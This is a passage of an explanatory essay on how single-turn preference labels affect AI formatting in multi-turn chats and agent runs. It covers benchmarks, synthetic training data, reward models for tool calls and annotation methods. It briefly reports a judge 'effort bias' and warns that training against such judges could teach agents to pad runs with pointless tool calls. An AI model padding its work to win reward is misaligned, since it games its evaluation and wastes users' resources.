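Most of the models lost in comparisons with themselves. General ability doesn't prevent this, since GPT-5 Chat has the best single-turn score in the table but won only 40.2% of its comparisons. Meta's multi-turn labels don't seem to have prevented it in the Llama models either.

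The two measures disagree for several models. GPT-5 Nano did slightly better in conversation when GPT-4 was the opponent, but it won only 41.1% of the time against itself. Graf and colleagues argue that when a model is very weak or very strong, its general chat ability mostly determines its score against GPT-4, which could hide the effect of the earlier turns.

Length could be another reason, because the self-comparison doesn't adjust for it. The judge's instructions also come from AlpacaEval, and they are to pick the best output, not the one that suits the conversation. A model might write a short, plain reply because the history has already covered some points, or because GPT-4's replies in the history were short and plain, like the single paragraph without Markdown in the sports example. A judge that favors long, formatted answers would count that reply as a loss. Some losses may therefore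 come from models that sensibly stopped repeating themselves, so a score below 50% doesn't show that a model's formatting got worse in conversation.

The benchmark also can't detect a formatting habit that builds up as a model imitates itself, because the conversation history never includes the tested model's own replies. Using histories from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo changed the self-comparison scores of Olmo 3 7B variants by at most two points, so the results don't depend much on which of the two models supplied the replies.

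### Adding turns to existing preference pairs

The training method starts from a single question u, which may already have a preference label with a preferred reply a and a rejected reply b. GPT-4.1 generates one to seven other user messages from u. Some are related questions, like those of a user exploring a subject, and others are paraphrases of u, like those of a user unhappy with the first answer. The method puts these messages, with replies, before u to form a history h. Because u is still the last message, the developer can keep a, b and the label, and change only the context from u to (h, u).

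The generated messages don't depend on one another, so the developer needs no simulated user and the conversation can't wander off topic. Applying the method to a large dataset therefore takes few resources.

A developer who keeps the old label assumes that the history doesn't change which reply is better. This will usually be true for factual accuracy, but it is doubtful for format. After several turns about her prescription, the pharmacy's customer probably doesn't want the full guide with headings, even if an annotator preferred it for the bare question. A reward model trained on the stacked version would learn to score the guide higher even at the eighth turn. The method could thus extend single-turn formatting preferences to long conversations.

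Graf and colleagues labeled the stronger model's reply as preferred, either GPT-4.1 over GPT-3.5 Turbo or Qwen 3 32B over Qwen 3 0.6B. They trained Olmo 3 7B with DPO on its usual preference mixture without multi-turn data, then repeated the training with synthetic conversations added. The additions in the table below also include self-talk, in which a language model plays the user and amends its instructions, asks for clarification or follows up on an answer.

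| Added to the preference mixture | Wins against own single-turn reply | Win rate against GPT-4, in conversation | Win rate against GPT-4, single-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.0% | 37.4% | 42.8% |
| 10,000 conversations, cut to one turn | 38.9% | 38.6% | 50.1% |
| 10,000 conversations, cut to at most four turns | 42.9% | 39.3% | 45.0% |
| 10,000 conversations, uncut | 40.9% | 38.7% | 44.9% |
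| 20,000 conversations, uncut | 44.2% | 43.4% | 44.7% |

Preference training on the 20,000 conversations raised the self-comparison by 9.2 points, with almost no change on tests of instruction following and general knowledge. Additional multi-turn data also slowed the decline in win rate as conversations got longer. Using such data as worked examples instead raised the self-comparison more, from 30.1% to as much as 42.9%, but lowered instruction following and knowledge scores by about five points each. The researchers therefore recommend either preference training or having a strong model write the examples.

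The results with cut conversations support multi-turn data less strongly than the headline figure suggests. The full 10,000 conversations added 5.9 points, but additional single-turn chat data alone added 3.9. The remaining two points could be noise, because each score comes from a single run. The cut and uncut versions led to nearly the same win rate against GPT-4 in conversation, 38.6% and 38.7%. The gap between single-turn and multi-turn scores was smaller with the uncut version only because single-turn replies had improved less.

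The larger set did raise the win rate in conversation, to 43.4%. The paper includes no shortened version of those 20,000 conversations, so it is unknown how much the extra turns contributed.

Neither the benchmark nor the training experiments include a separate score for format. The benchmark produces two replies from the same model to the same request, one with a history and one without, so a researcher could count the lists, headings and words in each pair. Running the test once with plain histories and once with formatted ones would show how much models copy the formatting in the history.

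## Tool outputs and agent runs

Even in a long chat, a person usually reads each reply before the model writes the next. An agent (a model that works through a task by calling tools) may write dozens of messages after a single request. Most of these go to programs, and the person may read only the last.

Suppose the pharmacy's programmer asks a coding agent why some customers get their refill reminders twice. The agent searches the code, opens some files, runs the tests, changes a few lines, runs the tests again, records the change and reports back. With invented but plausible sizes, the run contains this text:

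| Text | Tokens | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer's request | 40 | The model |
| Files, search results and test logs | 24,000 | The model |
| Tool calls, including the edit | 1,500 | Programs |
| Notes between the calls | 400 | The programmer, if the product displays them |
| Final report | 150 | The programmer |

Programs produce 92% of this text. The model writes 2,050 tokens, of which about three quarters are sent to programs and 7% make up the report. In the notation for contexts, the tool outputs o fill almost all of x, and the reply y changes from one message into a sequence of calls, notes and a report. Labeling a reply to a bare question resembles only the situation in the last row of the table, and only loosely, because the annotator has seen the whole exchange while the programmer has not seen most of the work.

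### Tool calls, files and commits

A tool call consists of a function's name and its arguments. If the model puts a search term in bold, the program searches for the asterisks too. If the model wraps new code in the backticks that mark a code block in chat, the backticks end up in the file and the code won't run.

Gross errors of this kind seem to be rare. Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRM*, collected 1,500 wrong calls from 25 models for their benchmark FC-RewardBench, and only 15 of them had the wrong output format. The most common fault, with 650 cases, was a wrong value for an argument. (Stray Markdown inside an otherwise valid argument might count as a wrong value, so the 15 could be an underestimate.)

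Some tool arguments are shown to the user. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends that operators of long-running agents define a tool whose only argument is a message for the user, which the product displays word for word. The model then has to format that message for display and the arguments of its other tools for software.

The clearest traces of chat habits in file handling are in a prompt for a test of command-line agents, which OpenAI prints in its GPT-5 guide. The prompt forbids the model to tell users to save a file or copy code into one when the model has already written the file. It also forbids showing the full contents of large files the model has written, unless the user asks. Both habits would be good behaviour in a chat window, where the user has only the reply and must copy the code from it.

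The same prompt includes an instruction to remove nearly all the inline comments the model has added, even if they look normal. Comments on every line help someone learning from the code, but maintainers have to skip over them for years. Anthropic describes the same fault in Fable 5, which can write comments that describe the next line of code if it isn't given guidance. Chat labels may have encouraged this, but so may the many programming tutorials on the web.

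Cursor had the reverse problem with GPT-5's code. The model's messages were long, with status updates and summaries that interrupted users, while its code was terse and full of single-letter variable names. Cursor shortened the messages by setting the API's verbosity parameter to low, and made the code more readable by asking in the prompt for high verbosity in code and coding tools only. A general preference for length can't explain the original difference between messages and code, because it would have made the code wordy as well.

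A finished change needs a commit message, a note that stays with it in the project's history. Git, the usual tool, displays these messages as plain text. If the message passes through Git's editor with the standard settings, Git treats any line starting with a pound sign as a comment and deletes it, so a Markdown heading disappears. The agent may then describe the change in a pull request, a proposal for colleagues to review, on a website that renders Markdown. Headings can help there if the change is large, but according to Anthropic, Fable 5 tends to structure these descriptions heavily unless told otherwise.

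Anthropic reports that the files Claude Opus 5 writes to disk, such as reports and summaries, are often longer than those of earlier models. It suggests instructing the model to avoid filler sections and redundant summaries.

### Progress updates and the final report

An update during the run should help the user notice when the agent has gone wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) suggests one or two sentences every few tool calls if something meaningful has changed, and at least one update every six steps or eight calls. Each should contain a concrete outcome, not just a plan. A model trained on chat to prefer complete replies would tend to turn every update into a small report with its own recap, and the user would have to read them all to find the one that matters.

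For the final message, OpenAI's sample rules depend on the size of the change:

| Change | Suggested length | Code in the message |
|---|---|---|
| One file, up to about 10 lines | 2–5 sentences or at most 3 bullets, no headings | At most one snippet of 3 lines |
| One area or a few files | 6–10 sentences or at most 6 bullets | At most two snippets of 8 lines |
| Many files | 1–2 bullets per file | At most two short snippets |

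The programmer's question about reminders would be the same whether the repair took three lines or three hundred. An annotator who sees only the question can't apply rules like these, because the right length for the reply depends on what the agent did.

The two developers also disagree about content. OpenAI tells the model in its sample to leave out checks that succeeded silently. Anthropic advises operators to have Fable 5 check every claim of progress against a tool result and state plainly what it has verified. Anthropic's version seems safer for a programmer who wasn't watching, since an agent that doesn't mention the tests may never have run them. OpenAI's version suits somebody who reviews small changes all day.

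### How well reward models judge calls and runs

Each item in FC-RewardBench contains a user's request, a list of available tools, a correct call and an incorrect one. In one example, the calls differ only in the number of players, which should be 6, not 5. Agarwal and colleagues tested eight reward models that score well on RewardBench, a general test mainly of chat, reasoning and safety. Most of them did poorly on tool calls, and their results were inconsistent. Six large language models acting as judges all scored above 80%, and the team's own reward models, trained on 180,000 examples with incorrect calls, did best.

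Skill at judging prose transfers poorly to judging tool calls. But every test item has only one turn, and the models never see what a call returns. *ToolRM* (2025), a separate paper with the same short title, describes a harder test built from multi-turn tasks, with wrong answers from seven strong models. This test also measures whether a model can pick the better call.

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, which tests judgements of whole runs. It has 1,171 pairs of agent runs, each pair on the same task with the same tools. The pairs cover complex planning, recovery from errors, refusal of unsafe requests, and cases where no available tool helps. About 70% of the runs are natural attempts by various models. The others contain planted faults, such as ignoring a budget or repeating a failed call unchanged.

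Language models scored the runs to label the better one in each pair, and two people independently judged 291 pairs as a check. The two people agreed well with each other (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.71 to 0.86), but that doesn't directly show how often they agreed with the models' labels.

The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a judge picked the better run. Guessing would give 50%.

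| Judge | Average of seven task groups | Hard multi-turn planning | Error recovery | No useful tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus (general model) | 70.0 | 68.8 | 73.8 | 63.7 |
| Inf-ORM 70B (reward model) | 69.2 | 65.0 | 69.8 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5 (general model) | 68.5 | 45.8 | 69.4 | 69.7 |
| Skywork V2 8B, Qwen version (reward model) | 66.5 | 61.4 | 75.4 | 65.5 |
| FsfairX 8B (reward model) | 61.7 | 53.4 | 65.1 | 54.7 |
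| QRM-Gemma 27B (reward model) | 52.8 | 49.1 | 49.3 | 56.9 |

Qwen-Plus had the highest average of the judges, but the order of the top three is uncertain because the group sizes imply a standard error of about 1.6 points for an average near 70%. The larger gaps are real, and model size doesn't explain them, since the 27-billion-parameter model barely beat guessing.

A judge that is right 70% of the time can still be useful. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues had Qwen-Plus choose among four attempts at each task, and the agent's score rose from 48.7 to 55.1. Always choosing the best attempt would have given 61.5.

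Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs under 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. It fell most steeply for the general models, probably because they read both runs at once. But the longest single run has 29,622 tokens, so an input can pass 32,000 only if it combines two unusually long runs, and the result above that length presumably comes from few pairs.

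The pattern is different when runs are grouped by number of turns. Accuracy was 58.5% for runs of up to five turns, peaked at 68.3% for 16 to 20, and fell to 57.5% above 30. It may be low on short runs because of the type of task, since the cases without a useful tool average only 2.2 turns. Above 30 turns, general models were also more accurate than reward models, at 65.8% against 52.0%. A developer can't predict from either count alone how accurately a judge will evaluate a long run.

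None of this measures formatting. Wang and colleagues deliberately matched the runs in each pair on length and style and discarded edits whose layout would have revealed the better run. In hard multi-turn planning, the better runs average 6,523 tokens and the worse ones 6,554. A reward model that added 0.8 points for headings in the final report would add them to both runs of a well-matched pair, leaving their ranking unchanged. Likewise, FsfairX's strong preference for bold text could have no effect on its score here.

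In the closest finding, which Wang and colleagues call an effort bias, judges often preferred an agent that made pointless tool calls to one that answered directly when no tool was needed. This resembles annotators' preference for replies that look thorough, and training against such a judge could teach an agent to pad its runs. Formatting might also influence training more on long runs than in chat, because a judge that can hardly tell which run is correct is more likely to choose by style. This is an inference from the low scores, and no one has tested it on these pairs.

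### Reports that are too compressed

Anthropic's guides also describe faults that chat labels would not predict. In October 2025, Anthropic warned that Claude Sonnet 4.5 might skip its summary after a tool call and go straight to the next action. The general guide of November 2026 still has this warning for the latest models. After a long run, Fable 5 can write a final report full of arrows, undefined labels and references to reasoning that the user never saw. For the reminder bug, that might be "timeout → job retry → dup send, fixed via guard B", with no explanation of guard B.

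Fable 5.1 writes fewer updates than Fable 5, and its last message may cover only the last step. Anthropic tells operators to check their own software first, because the API returns the model's short notes in blocks that are empty by default. Old prompts can also cause missing updates, since some operators told earlier, wordier models to save all their findings for the end.

The models have not become steadily terser. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 gives more regular updates during long runs. Opus 5 readily announces what it is about to do, and Anthropic warns that lowering the model's effort setting doesn't reliably shorten its messages to users.

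One conjecture is that training on agent tasks produces the compressed style because nobody reads the intermediate text. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that most reinforcement learning for agents rewards only a correct final result, so a clear note gets no more reward than a cryptic one. The single-letter variable names in GPT-5's code would fit this explanation, because variable names don't affect whether a test passes. But the paper did not study writing style, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives this explanation in its guides.

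A reward that ignores the notes is also not enough to make them shorter. Under the optimal policy, runs with equal rewards keep their original relative odds. Suppose 10% of runs use shorthand before training, and these succeed 66% of the time while the others succeed 60% of the time. The optimal policy then multiplies the odds of shorthand by at most 66/60, which raises its share to about 11%. If success rates are equal but the developer deducts 0.2 from the reward of a wordy run, the share rises to about 45% at β = 0.1. The conjecture is therefore much more plausible when training includes some direct pressure for brevity, such as a length penalty.

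There is also evidence against the conjecture. OpenAI states that it trained GPT-5 to give clear plans and consistent progress updates, so at least one developer trains the text between tool calls. Opus 5 presumably had plenty of training on agent tasks too, yet it narrates more.

The report may instead copy the style of the notes above it, much as a list in one chat reply can lead to a list in the next. By the end of a long run, the context is full of the model's own abbreviations. Anthropic's suggested instruction fits this explanation. It permits shorthand between tool calls but asks for a final message in full sentences, written for a reader who saw none of the work. An operator could also have a fresh copy of the model write the report from the facts, without the notes. The context probably caused the arrows if they disappear, and training is the more likely cause if they remain.

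## Hiring annotators to label longer conversations

Developers can collect preference labels with earlier turns in context by paying people to hold whole conversations with a model and judge its replies. They can also add system prompts and tool outputs. How closely the labeled conversations resemble real use depends on details such as who writes the user's messages and which reply the conversation continues from.

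### A label at every turn

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the procedure behind HH-RLHF. A crowdworker types a message asking for help with any text-based task. The interface shows two replies, which may come from the same model or from different ones. The worker picks the more helpful and honest reply, then continues the conversation from it. A typical conversation yields about four comparisons.

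The developer then unrolls each conversation into separate training examples. If u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the worker's messages, a₁ to a₃ the preferred replies and b₁ to b₃ the rejected ones, three turns become three examples:

| Example | Context | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u₁ | a₁ | b₁ |
| 2 | u₁, a₁, u₂ | a₂ | b₂ |
| 3 | u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, u₃ | a₃ | b₃ |

The Bradley–Terry loss treats these examples as independent, although they share a worker, a subject and much of their text. A worker who likes lists will probably favour them at all three turns. If the m comparisons in a conversation have a correlation of ρ with one another, N comparisons carry about as much information as

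N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. HH-RLHF has roughly 162,000 comparisons. With m = 4 and an invented ρ of 0.3, they would be worth about 85,000.

The small number of workers matters more for questions of taste. When Anthropic vetted its workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. Using such data to learn whether readers like bullet points is closer to surveying a few dozen people than thousands.

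Replies late in a conversation don't seem much harder for a reward model to score. Anthropic's reward models were somewhat more accurate on the first turn than on the second, and their accuracy stayed nearly constant after that.

### Continuing from the better reply

When labelled conversations always continue from the preferred reply, their histories contain fewer bad replies than a deployed model would face. Suppose the annotator chooses between two replies each turn, 10% of replies are bad, independently of one another, and the annotator avoids a bad reply whenever the other is fine. A bad reply then stays in the conversation only when both are bad, which happens 1% of the time. After five turns, about 5% of labelled conversations contain a bad reply, compared with 41% of conversations with customers, who get a single reply each turn. The pharmacy's model would therefore have few labelled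 examples of what to write after sending a list by mistake.

Choosing which reply to keep also makes the workers' preferred format more common in the conversation history. If 40% of candidate replies contain a list, and workers choose the list in 69% of pairs where only one reply has one, then 49% of the replies kept in the conversation will contain a list.

Anthropic did the opposite in its safety data, where workers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply, so the conversations got worse as they went on. Anthropic believes this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and recommends continuing from the better reply. A developer could also have the software pick at random which reply to continue from after each label. The history would then contain bad replies about as often as in deployment, though workers might find the conversations frustrating.

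### Labelling only the last reply

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* took the user messages from logged ChatGPT conversations. To keep ChatGPT's text out of the data, it had other models write new replies for the earlier turns. Two different models then wrote candidates for the last reply, and three to five annotators compared only those.

The user messages come from people with their own reasons for asking, which is an advantage over messages written for pay. But those people were responding to replies that have since been replaced. The message "explain step 4" may now follow a reply with three steps, and "please stop using bullet points" may follow a plain paragraph. If the earlier replies don't contain what the user complains about, an annotator can hardly tell whether the next reply respects the complaint.

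This design also takes more reading. The average context has 2,638 characters and the average reply 1,695, so an annotator reads about 6,000 characters per comparison, 44% of them context. Someone who labels a live conversation has already read the context. With three annotators per item, each finished label requires more than five times as much reading as a live label on replies of the same length. (The live worker does have to write messages, too.)

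The extra annotators make the labels more reliable. Only the person in a live conversation can choose how it continues, and Anthropic found that its researchers agreed with its crowdworkers 63% of the time. If both groups made independent errors at the same rate, one person from either group would pick the better reply about 75% of the time, and a majority of three people would pick it about 85% of the time.

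People don't always make the same choice twice, either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs of replies again three days later. They preferred the same reply in 68.0% of 75 comparisons.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* reports much higher agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.890, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the team first kept only the three closest ratings for each item and dropped items where those three still differed too much. This filtering creates some agreement by itself. If five people choose between two options at random, at least three will always agree. The effect is weaker on the six-point scale the annotators used, but it still inflates the figure. By comparison, *Llama 2* reports values between 0.37 and 0.55 on a similar statistic for its human evaluations, with the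 lowest values where two models were closely matched.

The filter could also remove many of the pairs that annotators judged by format, because those who like lists would disagree with those who like paragraphs.

Chat habits can enter the labels through annotation guidelines as well as annotators' own taste. The HelpSteer3 guidelines told annotators of code to check whether a reply had enough comments for readability. That is sensible for somebody reading code in a chat window, but in a software project it rewards a commenting habit that OpenAI's prompt for command-line agents tells the model to undo.

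### Writers as judges

In the HH-RLHF and Llama 2 projects, the person who wrote a prompt also judged the replies. This avoids a problem Ouyang and colleagues had with InstructGPT, whose labellers had to guess what other people's prompts meant. But it also limits the data to requests that annotators can think of and feel able to judge.

Anthropic selected its workers by reading samples of their conversations, not by checking the quality of their labels, expecting that people who wrote well would also judge well. The 63% agreement between the workers and Anthropic's researchers is a reason to doubt this, although we can't tell from it which group was wrong when they disagreed.

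Paid annotators also don't need the answers they get. Anthropic noticed that its annotators often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. Someone who needed the page would have clicked the link and found that it was broken. Judgments of formatting may have the same problem, because an annotator can like how a refill guide looks without ever having to follow it on a phone.

A developer could have the writer choose between replies during the conversation, then have two other people compare the same replies from the transcript. Pairs on which both later judges disagreed with the writer would be worth checking for information that the transcript lacks.

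### Labels for whole conversations

Some faults can't be seen in a single comparison. For example, a short recap may be helpful at the end of one reply but is tiresome at the end of every reply. *INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected labels for both single turns and whole conversations. Starting from 15,604 questions about text and images, AI models played both sides of the conversation and used tools to find, create and edit pictures. Human annotators then rated each turn on four dimensions and the whole conversation on five, including coherence of style. The dataset has 32,459 sets of annotations.

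Replies that scored well individually could still form a conversation with drifting style and missing steps. But judge models learned people's preferences better from single-turn labels than from whole-conversation labels. One likely reason is that a label on six turns doesn't show which turn had the problem. AI judges agreed with people about 60% of the time on single turns and considerably less on whole conversations. Models wrote the user messages and many replies contained pictures, so the results may not carry over to ordinary text chat.

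Meta's evaluation of Llama 2 had the same limitation. Raters judged only the last reply of each multi-turn conversation, and *Llama 2* acknowledges that it would be more interesting to have people complete a task and rate the whole experience.

### Repeated rounds on current models

Since a reward model is only reliable on replies like those it learned from, developers collect new labels in rounds as the policy changes.

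| Project | Rounds |
|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 86,000 comparisons on the original model, 54,000 on replies that an early reward model had selected, 22,000 on models updated roughly weekly |
| *Llama 2* | 14 weekly batches, growing from 5,561 to 249,356 comparisons |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 6 rounds, each with newly trained models |

Collecting labels in rounds lets annotators correct habits that training has created. If training on the first round makes lists too common, annotators in the second can vote against them. However, they will also see fewer pairs in which only one reply has a list. Such pairs make up 18% of random pairs when 90% of replies contain a list, compared with 50% when half do. Meta partly avoided this problem by drawing the two replies from different models, but the share of pairs that Llama 2's annotators considered nearly equal still rose sharply over the batches.

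Meta also deliberately collected more multi-turn conversations as the Llama 2 project went on, to make the data more complex. The average number of turns nevertheless fell from 4.4 in the first batch to 3.6 in the eighth and ninth, then rose to 4.3. Examples grew from 547 to 1,008 tokens, and the average reply grew from 159 to 259. Annotators' preference for long replies may have contributed to this growth, but Meta was also asking them to write harder prompts over time.

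Developers often throw away weak preferences because they are noisy. HH-RLHF leaves out comparisons with the weakest rating, and Meta trained Llama 3 only on pairs in which annotators called one reply "better" or "significantly better". Two replies with the same content and different formatting will often get a weak rating. Filtering could therefore discard the pairs that best isolate the effect of formatting and keep pairs in which the reply with a list also has the better answer. Showing annotators the operator's formatting rule should help, since an annotator who knows that the operator wants plain text has a reason to mark a strong preference.

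The Llama 3 project had another step that could isolate format. After choosing a reply, annotators could improve it by editing it or giving the model feedback. The edited reply then ranked above the chosen one, which ranked above the rejected one. If an annotator removes only the Markdown, the edited and chosen replies differ only in formatting. Meta doesn't report what the edits changed.

This work is expensive, and Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as a small one. Such a contract might deliver weekly batches for six weeks, and developers can expect to discard more of the early batches while they and the vendor work out the instructions. He adds that the default terms often prohibit the customer from releasing the data, which could help explain why outsiders have so few large multi-turn datasets to study.

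Neither Anthropic nor Meta seems to have measured how much the additional turns helped. To do so, they would have to train a second model on the same number of labels, all from first turns. Graf and colleagues made roughly this comparison, but with cheap synthetic turns instead of paid conversations.

### Ghost Attention

Meta measured how long Llama 2 retained a standing instruction. Evaluators gave a model a persona or a hobby at the start of a conversation and asked about it later. The model without special training answered correctly every time at turn 2, 10% of the time at turn 4 and never at turn 6.

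Meta called its remedy, the synthetic fine-tuning dialogues mentioned earlier, Ghost Attention. In the pharmacy's case, it would go like this:

1. Take an existing conversation and attach the instruction "reply in plain text" to every user message.
2. Have the latest model write the replies. It rarely forgets the instruction, because each message repeats it.
3. Delete the instruction from every message except the first.
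4. Train the model on the last reply only.

The model learns to write the same reply when the instruction appears only once, far back in the conversation, as it wrote when the instruction was nearby. OpenAI's advice to repeat a Markdown rule every few messages has a similar effect, but operators pay for that repetition in every conversation. The fourth step is needed because the earlier replies were written in a context that the training example no longer shows. *Llama 2* handles this mismatch by excluding those replies from the loss.

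Meta trained the model on instructions about hobbies, languages and public figures, sometimes in combination, and shortened half of them, for example from "Always act as Napoleon from now" to "Figure: Napoleon". The trained model answered correctly in every test up to turn 20. It also followed some instructions it had not been trained on, including one to answer in a single sentence, which is close to an operator's formatting rule. However, the evidence that it can follow untrained instructions is a few sample conversations, and the main test only checked whether the model remembered a fact about its role.

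The method can't teach a rule that the model breaks even when every message repeats it, because the last reply would then be a bad example. A developer would need a person or a filter to catch such replies.

### System prompts and tool outputs in the Llama 3 labels

At least one major developer, Meta, has collected preference labels under system prompts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that for part of the general English data, annotators wrote their own system prompts, then talked to the models and judged whether the models followed the instructions throughout the conversation. Meta wanted to improve control over length, format, tone and persona. It doesn't report how many of these labels it collected.

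The published example is a prompt for a meal-planning assistant. It describes a family of seven, asks for two or three days of meals at a time and tells the model to provide a grocery list once the user approves. It sets no length limit and doesn't mention where the replies will appear. An annotator who invents a prompt like this knows what it means, and has probably never had to revise it in response to customer complaints.

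Labeling tool use needed a different procedure because the model may write several messages before it answers the user. Annotators compared two messages at a time and chose one, or edited one if both had major problems. The conversation then continued with that message in the context. In the pharmacy example, an annotator would first choose between two database queries and then, with the customer's record on the screen, between two replies. When choosing a reply, the annotator would see the tool output, as the deployed model would. Annotators could not rank or edit the tool outputs.

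Meta began with single-turn tool use and later moved on to conversations and multi-step tasks. It first trained the models on synthetic examples so that annotators would have less to correct.

Meta found it largely impractical to have people annotate very long contexts, because reading them is so tedious. The coding agent in the pharmacy example read 24,000 tokens of files and logs. At three words for every four tokens and 250 words a minute, an annotator would need over an hour to read them.

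Meta relied mostly on synthetic data for long contexts during fine-tuning and used only short contexts in DPO. This didn't harm long-context performance as long as the fine-tuned model was already good at long contexts, perhaps because DPO involved fewer training steps than fine-tuning. The result supports the sceptics who think a strong starting model can make up for gaps in the preference labels. But it concerns task performance, and a model could find the right answer in a long document and still format it badly.

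### Operators, purposes and screens

Annotators in these projects mostly did not have a prompt from a real operator, need the answer themselves, or see it on the screen where a customer would read it. Lambert lists as open questions whether preferences from professional labellers transfer to the product's users and whether repetitive labelling changes the labellers' preferences.

The user's screen is easier to reproduce in annotation than the operator's prompt or the user's need. An annotation tool could display each reply in a phone-sized message bubble, with any asterisks exactly as the user would see them, and show a warning when the reply exceeds 320 characters. Real operator prompts are harder to get because they belong to the operators, and annotators can only pretend to have a user's need, such as needing a prescription.

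Covering many formatting instructions this way would also take many conversations. In the earlier calculation, 100 clean pairs were enough to estimate the effect of one instruction. Suppose a conversation yields four comparisons and only 18% of them contrast a list with plain text. Each instruction then requires about 139 conversations, and a thousand instructions require 139,000, more than three times as many as HH-RLHF contains. If annotators instead edited the formatting of the chosen reply at every turn to create the contrast, 25,000 conversations would be enough.

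## Synthetic system prompts, simulated users and AI judges

Developers who have no access to operators' prompts and no budget for long annotated conversations can use language models to generate both. One model writes system prompts, another plays the user, and a third judges the replies. This is cheap enough to cover thousands of formatting instructions, but its value depends on how closely the simulated operators and users resemble real ones.

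### One request under several system prompts

Developers of open models typically trained them with one stock system prompt, such as "You are a helpful assistant". Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, suspected that this was why such models coped badly with unfamiliar system prompts. They built a dataset, the Multifaceted Collection, in four steps:

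1. They took 65,653 requests from existing preference datasets, including Chatbot Arena and UltraFeedback, and removed requests that already stated preferences in the manner of a system prompt.
2. For each request, GPT-4 Turbo invented three sets of preferences covering style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness.
3. GPT-4 Turbo turned each set into a system prompt and wrote a reply to suit it.
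4. For each request, the researchers picked one of the three system prompts. The reply written for it became the preferred reply, and one of the other two became the rejected reply.

Labels on bare questions let a reward model learn a general bonus for lists, whereas pairs like these can force it to use the system prompt. Suppose reply a suits system prompt s₁ and reply b suits s₂, and the data include both the pair in which a wins under s₁ and the pair in which b wins under s₂. A reward model that ignores system prompts gives the two replies the same score difference d both times, so its average loss is

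½ [−log σ(d) − log σ(−d)].

This is smallest at d = 0, where it equals log 2 (about 0.69), the same as for guessing at random. The reward model can only do better if its scores depend on the system prompt.

The published data includes only one pair per request, so the reversed pair is missing. Three prompts and three replies could yield six pairs per request, or about 394,000 in total. Even so, if the researchers picked the system prompts arbitrarily, formatted replies should be rejected about as often as they are preferred, which leaves little general formatting bonus to learn.

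*SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) prints one of the pairs. The system prompt asks for lunchbox notes that draw on a child's favourite characters and hobbies. The preferred reply has notes for a young astronaut, an aspiring superhero and a little artist. The rejected reply has general affirmations and a reminder to be kind, and would be a fine answer without the system prompt. Both replies are numbered lists with a label on each item, so the pair provides no signal about whether to use lists. GPT-4 Turbo wrote all the replies. Where its usual formatting stayed the same under every system prompt, the pairs contain no contrast in format.

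The system prompts also differ from an operator's. GPT-4 Turbo wrote each one for a particular request, so nearly everything in the lunchbox prompt is relevant to lunchbox notes. An operator writes one prompt before any customer asks anything. When a customer asks about opening hours, most of the pharmacy's prompt is irrelevant, but the model still has to apply the line about plain text.

Lee and colleagues trained Janus, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the collection and tested it under 921 new system prompts. Human raters found it at least as good as GPT-3.5 Turbo in 72.4% of comparisons and at least as good as GPT-4 in 66.4%. It slightly outscored Llama 3 8B Instruct on three ordinary tests of helpfulness, so training on varied system prompts doesn't seem to have made it worse at general requests. However, this version of Janus learned by imitating all 197,000 replies, so its results support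 training on varied system prompts but not the use of preference pairs in particular.

### Steering a model with the pairs

Kim and colleagues used about 65,000 of the pairs to train a small add-on for a language model that they otherwise left unchanged. The add-on processes the system prompt separately from the conversation and scores each candidate for the next token by how well it fits that prompt. A reply's score is the average over its tokens, and training uses the Bradley–Terry loss. While the model writes, the method, SyRuP, takes the ten likeliest next tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

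ℓ + 0.05 · r + 2 · Δ.

Here ℓ is the model's own score for the token, r is the add-on's score, and Δ is how much ℓ changes when the real system prompt replaces a neutral one. Because ℓ already includes Δ once, the formula triples the system prompt's effect. If the pharmacy's instruction makes an asterisk slightly less likely, SyRuP makes it much less likely. Generating a response this way takes about 2.2 times as long.

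The table shows two tests. In the first, GPT-4o mini scored replies from 1 to 5 against a rubric written for each system prompt. In the second, IFEval, software checked whether replies obeyed instructions, such as a ban on commas, that had been moved into the system prompt.

| Model | Rubric score, unaided | Rubric score, SyRuP | IFEval, unaided | IFEval, SyRuP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 3.25 | 3.95 | 31.5% | 41.2% |
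| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.81 | 4.23 | 62.3% | 65.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.91 | 4.32 | 65.3% | 71.2% |

The preference pairs account for only part of these gains. With the Qwen model, the add-on alone raised the rubric score to 3.43, while Δ alone, which needs no training, raised it to 3.68. An older method that also compares the model with and without its instructions, but learns nothing from the pairs, reached 37.7%, 65.1% and 69.2% on IFEval. The pairs seem to have added between zero and four points on IFEval, the closer of the two tests to an operator's formatting rule.

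Kim and colleagues also rescored the Qwen replies with rubrics written for other system prompts on the same request. SyRuP's score fell from 3.95 to 3.58, and the unaided model's fell from 3.25 to 3.12. SyRuP's larger drop shows that its replies were more closely tailored to their system prompts. But it still led by 0.46 points, about two thirds of its lead under the original rubrics. Much of the improvement may therefore come from qualities that the judge rewards under any system prompt, although rubrics for the same request probably also overlap.

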